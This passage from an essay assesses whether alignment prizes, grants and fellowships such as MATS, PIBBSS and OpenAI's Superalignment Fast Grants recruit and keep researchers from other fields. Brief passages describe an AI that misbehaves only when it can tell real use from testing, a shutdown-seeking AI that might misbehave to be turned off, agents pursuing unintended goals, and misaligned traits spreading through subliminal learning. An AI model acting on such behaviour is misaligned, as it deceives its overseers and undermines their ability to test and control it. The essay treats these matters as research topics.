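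Another critic, who had published several papers on the shutdown problem, welcomed the attention to a neglected subject but found it strange to expect progress from 500-word essays that students would screen first. The critic also thought that mathematicians had already solved most of the technical problem, and that the main remaining difficulty was getting companies to use the solutions. They listed about ten papers. Other readers replied that these methods might not work for an AI capable enough to search for new ways of reaching its goals. Researchers who disagree this much about what remains unsolved are unlikely to agree on whether a contest entry has solved it.

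The critics were probably right that the panel would not impress senior machine-learning researchers. None of the winners from outside the field appears to have been one. But the panel did not deter Thornley, and philosophers may care less about conference papers. A funder that wants people from a particular discipline could reasonably include a judge they respect.

### Contests with targets that organisers can check

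More recent contests have avoided some of these arguments by asking for entries that organisers can test. In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, offered a bounty for reproducible examples of AI agents pursuing goals their users did not intend. Palisade received 295 submissions, about 50% more than ELK, and made nine awards. About 3% of submissions won, compared with 16% for the main ELK prizes. Entrants had to find a failure and show how to repeat it, which takes less theoretical background than designing a training method that no one can break.

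The hidden-trigger contest by Jane Street and Dwarkesh Patel went further, since the organisers already knew the answer. That answer can't be a lasting idea, although a general method for finding such triggers could be. Success depends on experimenting with a language model, which suits programmers and many physicists but gives a philosopher like Thornley little chance to use what he knows. Both contests are too recent for the two-year test.

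## Whether grants turned researchers to alignment for good

Grantees' later careers are harder to trace than those of contest winners, whom organisers name publicly. OpenAI seems never to have published a list of the people it paid through the Superalignment Fast Grants, the best-known attempt to fund newcomers to alignment. The UK AI Security Institute named the recipients of its Alignment Project grants in February 2026, too recently for the two-year test. The clearest case of an outsider who took a grant, stayed in the field and produced a lasting idea is a mathematician who received about $12,000 from a small private funder, though he was also on a fellowship when he made his discovery.

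### OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. That December, the company and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, put up $10 million for the Fast Grants. OpenAI wrote that it was actively looking for people new to alignment. According to a comment under *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, at least half the money came from Schmidt Futures, one of Schmidt's philanthropic organisations, so OpenAI's share may have been $5 million or less.

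The fund could have paid for 100 awards of the smallest size, $100,000, or five of the largest, $2 million. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* puts the acceptance rate below 2%. Assuming 50 awards, that rate implies more than 2,500 applications. Assuming also that each application took 20 hours, the unsuccessful applicants spent about 49,000 hours on them, or 27 years of full-time work. OpenAI did try to keep the burden low by asking for a short application that described the applicant's background, a concrete plan and why the plan mattered.

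More than 50 applicants competed for each award, which also weakens the programme's promise to newcomers. Reviewers could easily have filled the programme with established machine-learning laboratories without meaning to exclude anyone else.

Besides money, OpenAI promised successful applicants an invitation to a chat group shared with its own researchers and other people working on alignment, and it planned office hours where they could discuss their work. In return, it asked for a brief email every quarter and public results at the end of the grant. Those results should therefore exist, but outsiders can't collect them systematically without knowing whom OpenAI paid.

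The $150,000 student fellowships are probably the hardest to trace. OpenAI hoped to pay the computing money directly to students so that they could decide how to spend it, but a university that never handles a grant has less reason to announce it. University news pages are therefore likely to overrepresent large awards led by professors, who are also the least likely to be new to AI research.

### The awards that can be traced

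Two awards are reasonably easy to identify, one at Oxford and one at the University of Virginia.

Oxford announced its grant in November 2024. The lead researcher, Philip Torr, holds a chair in computer vision and machine learning, and his group already worked on AI safety. The grant funds the doctorate of Constantin Venhoff, whose own research agenda was the core of the proposal. Venhoff studies mechanistic interpretability, the work of finding out what calculations a model performs internally. Two other researchers joined the project, including Ani Calinescu from the computer science department, who also works on AI.

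In 2025 Venhoff, Torr and several colleagues published experiments on language models that reason step by step. They found patterns in a model's internal activity that went with habits such as backtracking or expressing doubt. They could make a habit stronger or weaker by adding or subtracting its pattern while the model was running. This is close to the subject Oxford proposed, although the grant may not have paid for this paper.

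Venhoff reached the two-year mark in November 2026, counting from Oxford's announcement. This is a weak test for a doctoral student, because a doctorate usually takes three or four years and few students leave their subject halfway through. Venhoff's first job after the thesis will be better evidence. In any case, Venhoff seems to be a young AI researcher whom the grant helped to specialise, rather than someone who left another discipline.

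Yu Meng, the Virginia recipient, is a computer scientist who already worked on language models. In 2024 Meng and two colleagues published a method for training a model on pairs of answers where people had preferred one to the other. Most definitions of alignment include such research because it concerns how to make a model do what people want, but it is also ordinary machine learning that companies use to improve their products. It is therefore hard to tell whether alignment is now Meng's main subject, or whether the grant changed what Meng worked on.

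Neither of the two lead recipients came from outside machine learning. Two awards are far too few to estimate what proportion of recipients did, and the others may include physicists or philosophers. But OpenAI's preferred topics favoured people who could train and examine models. One topic was weak-to-strong generalisation, which concerns whether a capable model can learn from a less capable supervisor without copying the supervisor's mistakes. A philosopher might have useful ideas about this, but would need a collaborator to run the experiments.

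An earlier Open Philanthropy programme published the names of its lead researchers, so their careers can be traced. It gave $15.7 million to projects on aligning deep-learning systems, led by 23 researchers, or about $680,000 each. Almost all of them already worked in machine learning or a neighbouring part of computer science or statistics. Samuel Bowman, then at New York University, stayed in the field and went on to lead alignment research at Anthropic. He had previously studied how computers process language, so he did change subject, but he was already working in machine learning. Others on the list, such as Dylan Hadfield-Menell and David Krueger, were known for alignment research before they received the grants.

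Surya Ganguli of Stanford appears both on Open Philanthropy's list and among the Alignment Project's grantees. He trained as a theoretical physicist, the kind of background funders want, but had moved into neuroscience and the theory of neural networks years before either grant. His return to alignment funding suggests that the subject has kept some of his attention, though he has many other interests.

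### After the Superalignment team broke up

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, left the company. OpenAI then dissolved the team, less than a year after creating it. Both were among the 18 people OpenAI had credited in its announcement of the grants.

Oxford announced its grant six months after the breakup, so at least some of the awards went ahead. But grantees lost some of the people they had expected to advise them. There is little public evidence about whether the chat group and office hours continued.

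OpenAI had also hoped to extend the student fellowship beyond its first year, but there is no sign that it did. Its next fellowship for outside researchers was the Safety Fellowship, announced in April 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), the company described it as a pilot, to run from September 2026 to February 2027. OpenAI announced it hours after *The New Yorker* reported on the closure of the company's Superalignment team and of a second team that worked on preparing for highly capable AI.

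The loss probably mattered least to professors, who already had salaries, students and colleagues. A graduate student new to alignment had only a year of funding, and may have hoped that researchers at OpenAI would later write a reference, renew the grant or offer a job. If the grants were meant to keep newcomers in the field, these connections were an important part of what OpenAI offered.

### The Alignment Project

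The UK AI Security Institute was even more explicit about wanting outsiders. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) appeals to researchers in many fields who "may have never considered this topic before". The institute opened the fund in July 2025 with just over £15 million, and by February 2026 new partners had raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Schmidt Sciences, another of Eric Schmidt's organisations, was one of the original backers, so OpenAI and Schmidt had now both funded the two programmes.

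| | Superalignment Fast Grants | Alignment Project, first round |
|---|---|---|
| Money available | $10 million | £27 million, not all for this round |
| Size of award | $100,000 to $2 million, or $150,000 for a student | Usually up to £1 million |
| Applications | Unclear | More than 800, from 466 institutions |
| Success rate | Below 2%, according to Oxford | About 7% |
| Planned wait after the deadline | Up to 4 weeks | 8 to 10 weeks |
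| Help from the funder | Chat group and office hours after the award | Four weeks with an adviser before the final decision |

About one applicant in eight reached the shortlist, and 60 of the 101 shortlisted won funding. Outsiders who were shortlisted also had four weeks of help from someone who knew the subject. Reaching the shortlist was the harder step. A newcomer had to write a persuasive outline before receiving any help, and the institute's timetable allowed only a week between the deadline and the first decisions. Applicants came from 42 countries, but the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts the funded projects in only eight.

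According to UK AISI, the 60 projects cover mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields, but its announcement does not give a breakdown by discipline. Counting them by discipline would also require some judgement, because learning theory is the mathematical study of how machines learn, and many of its researchers work in machine-learning departments.

The clearest example of work from another field is a project led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris. In one part, they study how an AI system's behaviour changes as it adapts to a user's preferences, and what trade-offs this creates. The rest is about forgetting, which they call memory design. Economists have long studied how people behave when they know different things, but a developer can make an AI forget what happened yesterday, which an employer can't do with a worker.

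A simple example, which is not taken from the project, shows why that might help. Suppose an AI has ten chances to misbehave, nine of them in tests and one in real use. Misbehaving gains it 5 points in real use and costs it 1 point in a test. An AI that can tell the two apart will misbehave once and gain 5 points. If the developer removes every memory and clue that would distinguish them, the AI's expected gain from misbehaving on any one occasion is

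0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.4

The AI now does better by behaving well every time, but a capable AI may work out which situation it is in from details the developer overlooked. Economists have tools for studying how much an agent can infer from partial information, so they could plausibly contribute something new to this problem.

Eva Silverstein and Ganguli are testing Energy Conserving Descent, a training method from physics that Silverstein developed with G. Bruno De Luca. Ordinary training is a little like a ball rolling downhill through treacle until it slows and settles in some valley. In Energy Conserving Descent, the ball has no friction, so it keeps its total energy and can't come to rest in a shallow valley. If its path is chaotic enough, physicists can calculate how likely it is to be in each region, much as they do for gas molecules spreading through a container.

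The Stanford team will test the method at a larger scale and see whether a change to one component of modern language models makes it work faster. It will then study whether developers can use this predictability to steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions and towards more complex, aligned ones. This last step makes the work an alignment project. Silverstein had already helped invent the method, so part of the grant pays to apply existing work to a new purpose. This may be more than relabelling, because nobody yet knows whether the method can provide this kind of control.

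The institute also highlighted a project by LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in machine learning. This grant does not bring in anyone from another field. It supports LawZero's work on an AI in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and a further system tracks which of the AI's information comes from reliable sources.

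The two-year test can't be applied to any of the 60 projects before early 2028. Even then, counting the researchers who stay in alignment may be an unfair way to judge some projects. Bergemann and Morris are senior economists with large research programmes who could solve an important alignment problem while spending most of their time on economics. Whether their ideas last would be a better measure of that grant. The younger researchers on each project are more likely to change careers, so their later jobs deserve at least as much attention as those of its famous leaders. An early count could also overstate how many researchers stay, since the biomedical scientists in Myers's study drifted back towards their old subjects only after four to five years.

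The AI Security Institute had planned to accept applications for a second round in summer 2026. By August, its *The Alignment Project* page listed applications as closed and a similar programme that year as unlikely, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. Money already awarded is unaffected, but the next step is less certain for newcomers whose first project goes well and for anyone who narrowly missed the first round and spent the following months improving a proposal.

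### Small grants to individuals

Some funders pay individuals to spend a few months learning about alignment, often before they have a research project. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports work on risks to humanity's future, calls these upskilling grants. It commonly offered new recipients about 70% of what they might earn in industry. At that rate, an engineer who could earn $150,000 a year would receive about $44,000 for five months. These grants pay well above the usual fellowship stipend and don't require moving to another city, but they don't come with a mentor.

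Applications to the fund rose from an average of 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. Between January 2022 and April 2023, half of its applicants got an answer within 29 days.

*Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant* describes one recipient's experience. The recipient had a computer science degree from a university ranked around 1,000th in the world, three and a half years of experience as a software engineer, and almost no knowledge of machine learning beyond half of an online course. The grant paid for full-time study, during which the recipient won a place at MATS in a cohort that included many doctoral students from leading universities. The recipient planned to look for work as a research engineer at an alignment organisation afterwards. The grant did what an upskilling grant should do, since a fellowship might well have rejected the same person five months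 earlier.

The account ends before the job search, so it does not show whether the author became a long-term researcher. That information is also missing for most of the fund's recipients. When a donor asked in 2023 what share of them were doing useful work several years later, a fund manager replied that there were no public figures. The fund had done some informal checks, which the manager found encouraging, and was planning a fuller evaluation with outside groups. By then it had been making these grants in large numbers for only a year or two.

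Everyone the fund paid in that period has now passed the two-year mark, but independent researchers would struggle to find them all. Fifty-two recipients, who shared $1.41 million, asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants. Most of these grants were for $30,000 or less. One of the fund's managers suspected that some people early in their careers did not want a small grant to link them publicly with the effective altruism movement. Without those reports, a search of public records will miss many of the people who tried alignment and left. People who stayed are easier to find because their names are on papers and staff pages.

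Small grants can also be an unreliable source of income. At the end of 2022 the fund had less money to give and raised its standards to a level that would have excluded 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. In mid-2023 it put on hold about 40% of the grants that still met the new standard. One applicant reported waiting four months and sending two emails without an answer, and a manager apologised. Such delays are hard on people who have left a job to retrain and need a second grant.

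### The mathematician and the glitch tokens

The funder who commented on *Alignment Fellowship* thought small grants by people with good judgement were "dramatically more impactful" than grants by larger grantmakers. The main evidence was the mathematician who found glitch tokens after receiving a $12,000 grant. The resulting post was for a time the third most upvoted piece of research on a leading alignment forum.

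The funder did not name the recipient, but the description fits Matthew Watkins, an unusual newcomer. According to Collective Ink's *Matthew Watkins*, he finished his doctorate in 1994 and left academia to travel. He later kept an online research archive and held an honorary fellowship at Exeter. He and Jessica Rumbelow published the discovery in early 2023.

Before a language model processes text, software divides it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model represents each token as a list of numbers. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) sorted these lists into clusters and looked for the token closest to the centre of each. The same few odd strings kept turning up, including the username-like one in the title, where they had expected typical members of each cluster.

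When they prompted a model to repeat the strings, it often failed, and its output was an evasion, an unrelated word or an insult. They then tested all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. An automatic comparison removed all but a few thousand, and a second test with ChatGPT left 374. They classed 241 of these as merely confusing, mostly fragments of familiar words, and 133 as truly strange.

Their explanation was that developers had built the list of tokens from one collection of web text and trained the models on another, more carefully chosen one. Some tokens were common in the first collection, perhaps because they came from gaming logs or online shops, but almost absent from the second, so the models had learned very little about how to handle them. For alignment, this was a vivid example of how a system that seems sensible in ordinary use can behave bizarrely on input unlike its training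 data.

Watkins and Rumbelow credit a different programme. They describe the research as two months of work at SERI MATS, as MATS was then called, and do not mention a grant. MATS also lists their *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* among its fellows' research, with Rumbelow under the surname Cooper. Hachette Australia's *Matthew Watkins*, a biography from his publisher, also places the discovery at SERI MATS.

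These accounts are compatible. The grant may have paid for the study that prepared Watkins for the fellowship, or for his living costs around that time. But both the funder and MATS can list the discovery as a success, so anyone who adds up the results of grants and fellowships separately will count it twice. The funder may well be right that it "found" Watkins, but the claim that $12,000 bought the discovery leaves out the contributions of a mentor, a cohort and a co-author.

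Watkins probably passes the test for a lasting researcher. In 2026 his publisher described him as a mathematician and AI safety researcher, and that August it released *SolidGoldMagikarp*, his book about the discovery. But a publisher has a reason to emphasise an author's expertise, and writing a popular book is not the same as doing alignment research, so his case is less clear than those of contest winners Marks and Turner.

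Other people have kept using the idea. In January 2025 they looked for glitch tokens in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that September they used them to investigate what OpenAI had trained an open-weight model on. A reviewer later noted under the original post that newer versions of the affected models had mostly lost the strange behaviour, and that researchers now understood its cause. Glitch tokens are therefore a useful tool and a good warning, but they are not an alignment method.

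The funder describes one success and does not list the unsuccessful grants. If only one in ten such grants produced a researcher like Watkins, each success would cost about $120,000, close to the $100,000 in prize money for each clearly identified newcomer who stayed after the contests. A higher success rate would make small grants look cheap, but a larger programme without this funder's contacts might not find ten more researchers like him.

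## Whether fellows from other fields stay in alignment

MATS reports that 80% of the people who finished its fellowship before 2025 work in AI safety or security, but not how many of them came from outside machine learning. PIBBSS, now Principles of Intelligence, and the Center for AI Safety recruited almost entirely from other fields, but neither seems to have published a retention rate. Public records suggest that MATS kept a larger share of its fellows, while the other two produced ideas less like those already in the field.

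### What a fellow costs

The first full-scale MATS programme, in summer 2022, had 31 fellows and seven mentors. The winter 2023–24 programme had 63 fellows and 20 mentors, and MATS's *Summer 2025* reports 98 fellows and 57 mentors. By summer 2026 there were about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The number of fellows per mentor therefore fell from more than four to just over one, which should help newcomers who need a lot of guidance.

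MATS has also become harder to get into. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the program, once put its acceptance rate at about 15%. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) counts 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026, up from 878 three cohorts earlier. Fewer than 6% of the summer 2026 applicants received an offer.

The table compares what each programme pays directly for a fellow, meaning the stipend or salary plus any research budget.

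| Programme | Recent size | Direct cost per fellow |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | About 120 | $27,000 for 12 weeks |
| PIBBSS, winter 2026–27 | About 20 | $9,000 to $12,000, plus accommodation |
| Philosophy fellowship, 2023 | 12 | $80,000 for seven months |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | More than 200 since early 2025 | About $125,000 for four months |
| OpenAI residency | About 30 a year | About $105,000 in salary for six months |
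| OpenAI Safety Fellowship, 2026–27 | No public figure | No public figure |

The MATS figure combines a $15,000 stipend with $12,000 for computing. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* puts Anthropic's stipend at a little over $65,000 and its research budget at roughly $15,000 a month. The OpenAI figure excludes computing, so the residency looks cheaper than it is. None of these figures includes offices, staff or mentors' time. In 2023 PIBBSS needed the equivalent of one and a half full-time organisers for 18 fellows.

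The philosophy fellowship is the only one for which a figure close to the full budget is public. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023) records a grant of $1,433,000, or about $119,000 for each of the 12 fellows. Some of that money paid for a technical workshop and competition prizes, so the fellowship itself cost the donor less.

### How MATS arrives at its figures

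In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, the last of which ran in summer 2023. Seventy-two people replied, or 46% of those eligible. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on controlling AI systems, and 29% were doing independent alignment research. MATS added the two groups to get 78%. Only one respondent was working on making AI more capable.

A response rate of 46% implies about 157 alumni, of whom 56 said they were still in alignment and 85 did not reply. The share of all alumni who stayed must therefore be between these limits:

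lowest = 56 ÷ 157 ≈ 36%

highest = (56 + 85) ÷ 157 ≈ 90%

Both extremes are unlikely. If people who didn't reply were half as likely to have stayed as people who replied, the overall share who stayed would be about 57%.

Independent research is also a broad category, which can include both established researchers who prefer to work alone and people living on small grants while looking for jobs. MATS reports that within five months of finishing its spring 2024 extension, 61% of the 36 participants were working full time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some safety work. A third were independent researchers and 22% were pursuing a PhD, but only 6% worked at technical safety organisations, and 17% had not found a job. These people had already won extra funding on the strength of their work, so one would expect them to do better than the average fellow.

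The newer figure of 80% instead measures the share of MATS's pre-2025 alumni who work "directly in AI safety/security". That category is broader than alignment and would include someone who writes AI policy or protects a company's models from theft. MATS was already using the figure when it recruited for summer 2026, so some of those alumni had finished the programme only about a year earlier. A person can count towards either the 78% or the 80% without passing the two-year test for a lasting researcher.

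MATS (2026) also analysed a survey from the third quarter of 2025, with 123 respondents. It warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to reply, so it treats the results as an upper bound. The breakdown by employer is hard to use because the text and the table disagree. The text gives the share working at AI safety organisations as 50% to 80% or more across cohorts, but the table has no cohort below 83%. In the table, 94% of the 18 respondents from the latest cohort supposedly worked at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable models. These categories may overlap, since someone on Anthropic's alignment team might fit both.

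The share of fellows counted as staying in alignment depends on how a survey treats jobs at AI companies. Under the definition used here, a job on a company's alignment team counts and a job making its models more capable does not. An independent researcher reviewed 647 profiles from nine AI safety and governance fellowships and found that about 30 people (4.5%) worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. The researcher found that a similar share of fellows were still in AI safety to the share MATS reports, but used AI tools to extract the data and judged by eye what counted as safety work. Someone who thinks that even the safety teams help companies build dangerous systems faster would want to subtract those jobs too, but can't do so from the published totals.

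### Who the MATS fellows were

MATS publishes its applicants' level of education but not their discipline. This makes the 80% figure nearly useless for judging how well it keeps people from other fields. Overall retention is a weighted average:

overall = *q* × *r* + (1 − *q*) × *s*

Here *q* is the share of fellows from other fields, *r* is the share of them who stay, and *s* is the share of everyone else who stays. If a quarter of fellows came from other fields, an overall rate of 80% would be consistent with anywhere from 20% to 100% of them staying. The 20% case would require all the other fellows to stay.

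Mentors' choices give some idea of which outsiders get in. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* (2026) calculated which scores best predicted whether a mentor would want each of 480 applicants for experimental work. Research skill, adjusted for relevance, received 57% of the weight, mathematics 23%, and machine-learning engineering none. MATS's heavy discount on research in distant fields was already close to the best fit, so mentors seem to have discounted it about as much. A mathematician with little engineering experience therefore has a reasonable chance, but a biologist with an equally good research record probably has a worse one. Only 65 of the 480 were successful, so the exact weights are uncertain.

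The applicants' education supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. People with doctorates made up 20% to 28% of applicants in the four cohorts before summer 2026, but only 8% in summer 2026. Some of this drop may not be real, because the categories for summer 2026 add up to only 75%. Still, most applicants have a bachelor's or master's degree, so MATS probably redirects more people who are just starting their careers than people who are already established.

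Sam Marks, the mathematician who won an ELK prize, was a fellow in the summer 2022 MATS cohort. He and Watkins show that people from other fields can stay in alignment after MATS, but a retention rate can't be estimated from two famous alumni. A fair estimate would require knowing the earlier training of all 31 members of that first large cohort, including those who left and no longer mention the programme.

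### What happened to PIBBSS fellows

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligence) reports much more about its fellows' backgrounds. Its 2022 cohort included about five philosophers, four neuroscientists or cognitive scientists, four people from physics and complex systems, three biologists and a chemist. Almost all the fellows who stay in alignment therefore came from another field.

PIBBSS gives only a vague account of where its fellows went. It counts more than 73 alumni and says some are in universities or government, while others are at AI safety labs or work independently. Those in universities could be working on alignment or could have returned to a field such as evolutionary biology. After the first fellowship, PIBBSS decided not to publish a detailed evaluation of the projects, partly because the work was unfinished and its value depended on each mentor's own views. It offered to discuss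 a fuller report with evaluators.

The 2023 PIBBSS fellowship had 18 fellows and 11 mentors. Its organisers, Nora and Dusan (2024), were "positively surprised" by how committed fellows remained to work on AI risk, and thought the results were better than in 2022. The typical fellow was near the end of a PhD or a postdoctoral researcher, with about three more years of research experience than the typical 2022 fellow. Some fellows joined safety organisations such as Apart Research, and others published, taught courses on AI safety or became PIBBSS affiliates. *Retrospective* gives no percentages for these outcomes.

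Judging by staff pages and later papers, at least two of the 18, or 11%, appear to pass the two-year test for staying in alignment. Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, who trained as a physicist, went on to lead research at Apart. Martín Soto came from mathematical logic and worked at PIBBSS on updateless decision theory, which studies agents that choose a policy in advance and keep to it whatever they later learn. Soto then co-authored 2025 research, led by Jan Betley, on models trained to write insecure code. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has continued to write about AI, but on liability, which is governance and not alignment. The real share is almost certainly higher, because this count misses people with less visible careers.

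PIBBSS fellows may also be less new to alignment than their degrees suggest. Of the 31 PIBBSS fellows among the independent researcher's 647 profiles, five had already done another AI safety fellowship. PIBBSS deserves only part of the credit for those five people's change of field.

### What happened to the philosophers

The Center for AI Safety ran its philosophy fellowship from January to August 2023. Its job advertisement, *Research Fellow*, invited PhD students, graduates and professors of philosophy to apply, and required no AI experience. Fellows chose their own projects. The fellowship was full time and in San Francisco, so they couldn't easily combine it with other work, and one interested student was unsure about taking seven months away from a PhD.

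Elliott Thornley is the clearest example of a fellow who stayed in alignment. According to the University of Oxford, he became a postdoctoral researcher there in 2023, and his work since then has been mainly about AI shutdown. His move into the field can also be credited to the AI Alignment Awards.

Several others still work on AI but not mainly on alignment. Robert Long went on to lead Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. Simon Goldstein has continued to write about the agency, welfare and legal rights of AI systems. William D'Alessandro is interested in how AI could transform many parts of life and has written papers on psychology research and biological risk, according to a profile from MINT, a research group on the philosophy of AI. D'Alessandro had previously published on mathematical proof, so this was a change of direction.

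For some fellows, AI became one subject among several. According to MINT's *Nick Laskowski*, Laskowski is an assistant professor who works primarily in moral and social philosophy and has several projects on AI, two of which began at the fellowship. MINT's *J. Dimitri Gallow* mentions a particular interest in how AI relates to the theory of rational choice, which was already close to Gallow's field. Cameron Kirk-Giannini kept a post at Rutgers and a wide range of interests. According to Rutgers University, Kirk-Giannini began turning to questions about AI as a graduate student, years before the fellowship.

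There is too little public evidence to say whether the other five work mainly on alignment. Nathaniel Sharadin, Jacqueline Harding and Mitchell Barrington all wrote about AI during the fellowship, and Sharadin later worked with D'Alessandro on biological risk.

On the strict test, one philosopher in 12 clearly stayed in alignment, while at least seven kept AI among their subjects. The donor paid up to $1.4 million for one lasting researcher if only Thornley counts, or about $205,000 each if the seven do. The strict test probably undervalues the programme, because academic philosophers can contribute to alignment without giving up the rest of their work. Center for AI Safety (2023) reports 21 papers from the fellowship and more than 30 submissions to a journal's special issue that the fellows started. That issue may have drawn more philosophers to the subject, at least briefly, than the fellowship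 did.

The organisers told a reader of *Announcing a Philosophy Fellowship for AI Safety* that they would be excited to run the programme again the next year if it went well. There is no sign of a second philosophy cohort. In summer 2026 the Center for AI Safety instead ran a shorter fellowship on AI and society for scholars in subjects such as economics and law, meant to give them room to "pivot research agendas toward AI".

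### Fellows and residents at AI companies

Anthropic planned its fellowship as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. The programme now lasts four months, and more than 200 people have taken part. Anthropic reports that over 65% of fellows have published work from the fellowship and that over 35% of those in past cohorts joined the company to work full time on AI safety. It says it has helped many others into safety jobs elsewhere but gives no number, so the total share who stayed in AI safety is higher than 35% by an unknown amount.

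Anthropic mentions successful fellows from physics and mathematics but doesn't say how many. A software engineer with years of experience training neural networks and a physicist who had never trained one both count towards the 35%. The selection process probably favours the engineer, since USC Viterbi's *Apply Today* (2026) describes strong Python programming as the main technical requirement. The same notice lists tracks for improving the performance of machine-learning systems and for reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results. Fellows on those tracks could take jobs that have little to do with alignment, so future retention figures will need to separate them from other fellows.

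OpenAI's residency may have the highest retention, if retention means staying with the organisation. Lazarus reported in 2025 that the company makes permanent offers to nearly all residents who perform well. But OpenAI doesn't report how many of them join alignment teams, and former residents are hard to identify from public profiles. One confirmed case is Jonathan Ward, who joined the alignment team through earlier OpenAI programmes.

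The OpenAI Safety Fellowship is under way until February, by which time each fellow should have produced a substantial piece of work such as a paper or dataset. OpenAI invited applicants from social science, cybersecurity and the study of how people use computers, as well as from computer science. Some of the fellowship's priority subjects, including privacy and severe misuse, are outside alignment.

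### Which design kept more people

MATS mostly places fellows on a mentor's existing agenda. On the most pessimistic reading of its survey, 36% of its early alumni were still in alignment in 2024. The comparable minimum is 11% for the 2023 PIBBSS cohort and 8% for the philosophers. But MATS could ask its alumni directly, while the other two figures depend on which fellows are easy to find. MATS also counted some people less than a year after they finished.

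The difference is still large enough to suggest that MATS keeps more of its fellows. This is plausible because a fellow who has spent three months on an established agenda can apply to every organisation that works on it, while a philosopher with a paper on the morality of AI agents has few potential employers in alignment and, often, a university post to return to. But MATS fellows are also closer to the field when they start. Nobody has compared similar newcomers under the two designs, so the design may explain only a small part of the gap.

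The programmes that asked fellows to bring their own discipline were better at producing distinct ideas. At PIBBSS in 2023, Matthew Lutz used research on predatory army ants to think about what groups of language models might do that a single model could not. Ninell Oldenburg built simulated agents that worked out a society's rules by watching others obey and break them. Nischal Mainali applied geometric methods from neuroscience to the internal workings of AI models. One fellow on a similar project learned that these methods can't be carried over unchanged and that some may be useless. A mentor with an established agenda would probably not have assigned many of these projects.

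The philosophers overlapped more, but they still disagreed in useful ways. Goldstein worked on an AI whose final goal is to be shut down, almost the reverse of Thornley's agent, which has no preference about when shutdown happens. People would make Goldstein's AI complete useful tasks before it could reach its goal. If it escaped their control, it would turn itself off. The obvious danger is that the AI might behave badly on purpose to get shut down sooner.

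### Ideas that others took up

Thornley's first paper from the fellowship, *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, challenged an argument that many alignment researchers accepted. They thought a capable AI would have to act as if it were maximising some measure of value, because any other agent would make choices that left it worse off by its own standards.

Suppose an agent owns A. It prefers A to A−, which is A with a small defect, but has no preference between B and either of them. It might swap A for B, then B for A−. Each swap looks acceptable, yet the agent ends up with something it likes less than what it started with.

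Thornley answered by giving the agent a rule against choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. If the agent gave up A and is later offered A−, it refuses. It can then have gaps in its preferences without losing anything. His shutdown proposal needs this result. If the gaps made the agent easy to exploit, it might learn to close them, and it would then care when it was shut down.

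Sami Petersen later formalised this defence. John Wentworth, who had helped judge Thornley's contest entry, and David Lorell replied that such an agent might still gain by committing in advance to fill some of its gaps. This is a serious objection for a system that can change itself, and researchers have not settled it.

Marks developed his best-known idea after MATS, while he was a postdoctoral researcher. It concerns two classifiers that give the same answers on all the available data but for different reasons, like the two reporters in the vault puzzle. In 2024 he and his colleagues trained a classifier to recognise professions from short biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could score perfectly by learning gender instead of profession.

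The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler parts that a person can often interpret. They found the parts that most affected the classifier's answers, looked at the text that activated each one, and switched off those that responded to gender. The classifier then became much better at recognising male nurses and female professors, although the researchers had not used such examples to correct it. The method requires someone to recognise which parts are irrelevant, which may be much harder for deception than for gender. Other researchers have since turned the task into a test for comparing sparse autoencoders. MATS's *Samuel Marks* describes a similar aim for his team at Anthropic, which wants to judge an AI by whether anything looks suspicious in how it reaches its answers, rather than by whether the answers look good.

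Weil's idea, which came out of the 2023 PIBBSS fellowship, uses the law to give companies a reason to make AI safer. A company that causes a large enough disaster can't pay for it, and no insurer would cover the loss. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives the company too little reason to prevent one. Weil proposed that when an AI causes a smaller accident that reveals a risk of catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages for the risk the company took. In simplified form,

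punitive damages = (chance of catastrophe × harm from catastrophe) ÷ chance of the smaller accident

Suppose a system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm and a 1% chance of causing a smaller accident that reveals the danger. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $100 million, so the court would add $10 billion to the damages if the smaller accident happened. On average, the company would pay $100 million, which equals the expected harm. Courts would struggle to estimate such small probabilities, and the incentive disappears if a catastrophe is likely to happen without a smaller accident first. Legal scholars now regularly discuss the proposal in work on AI liability. Machine-learning researchers would have been unlikely to produce it, although it does not show how to align a model.

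Anthropic's fellows have also produced an idea that others use, but the company doesn't say what they had studied before, so this isn't evidence about researchers from other fields. In their experiments on subliminal learning, a student model picked up a teacher model's preference for owls from lists of numbers. Misaligned behaviour could spread in the same way, even after careful filtering.

Simple algebra shows how this can happen. Suppose teacher and student start as the same model, and training has changed the teacher's internal settings by a small amount Δ. Let *J* describe how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its settings, and *η* the size of one training step. When the student learns to imitate the teacher's outputs, the overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

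*η* × |*J*Δ|²

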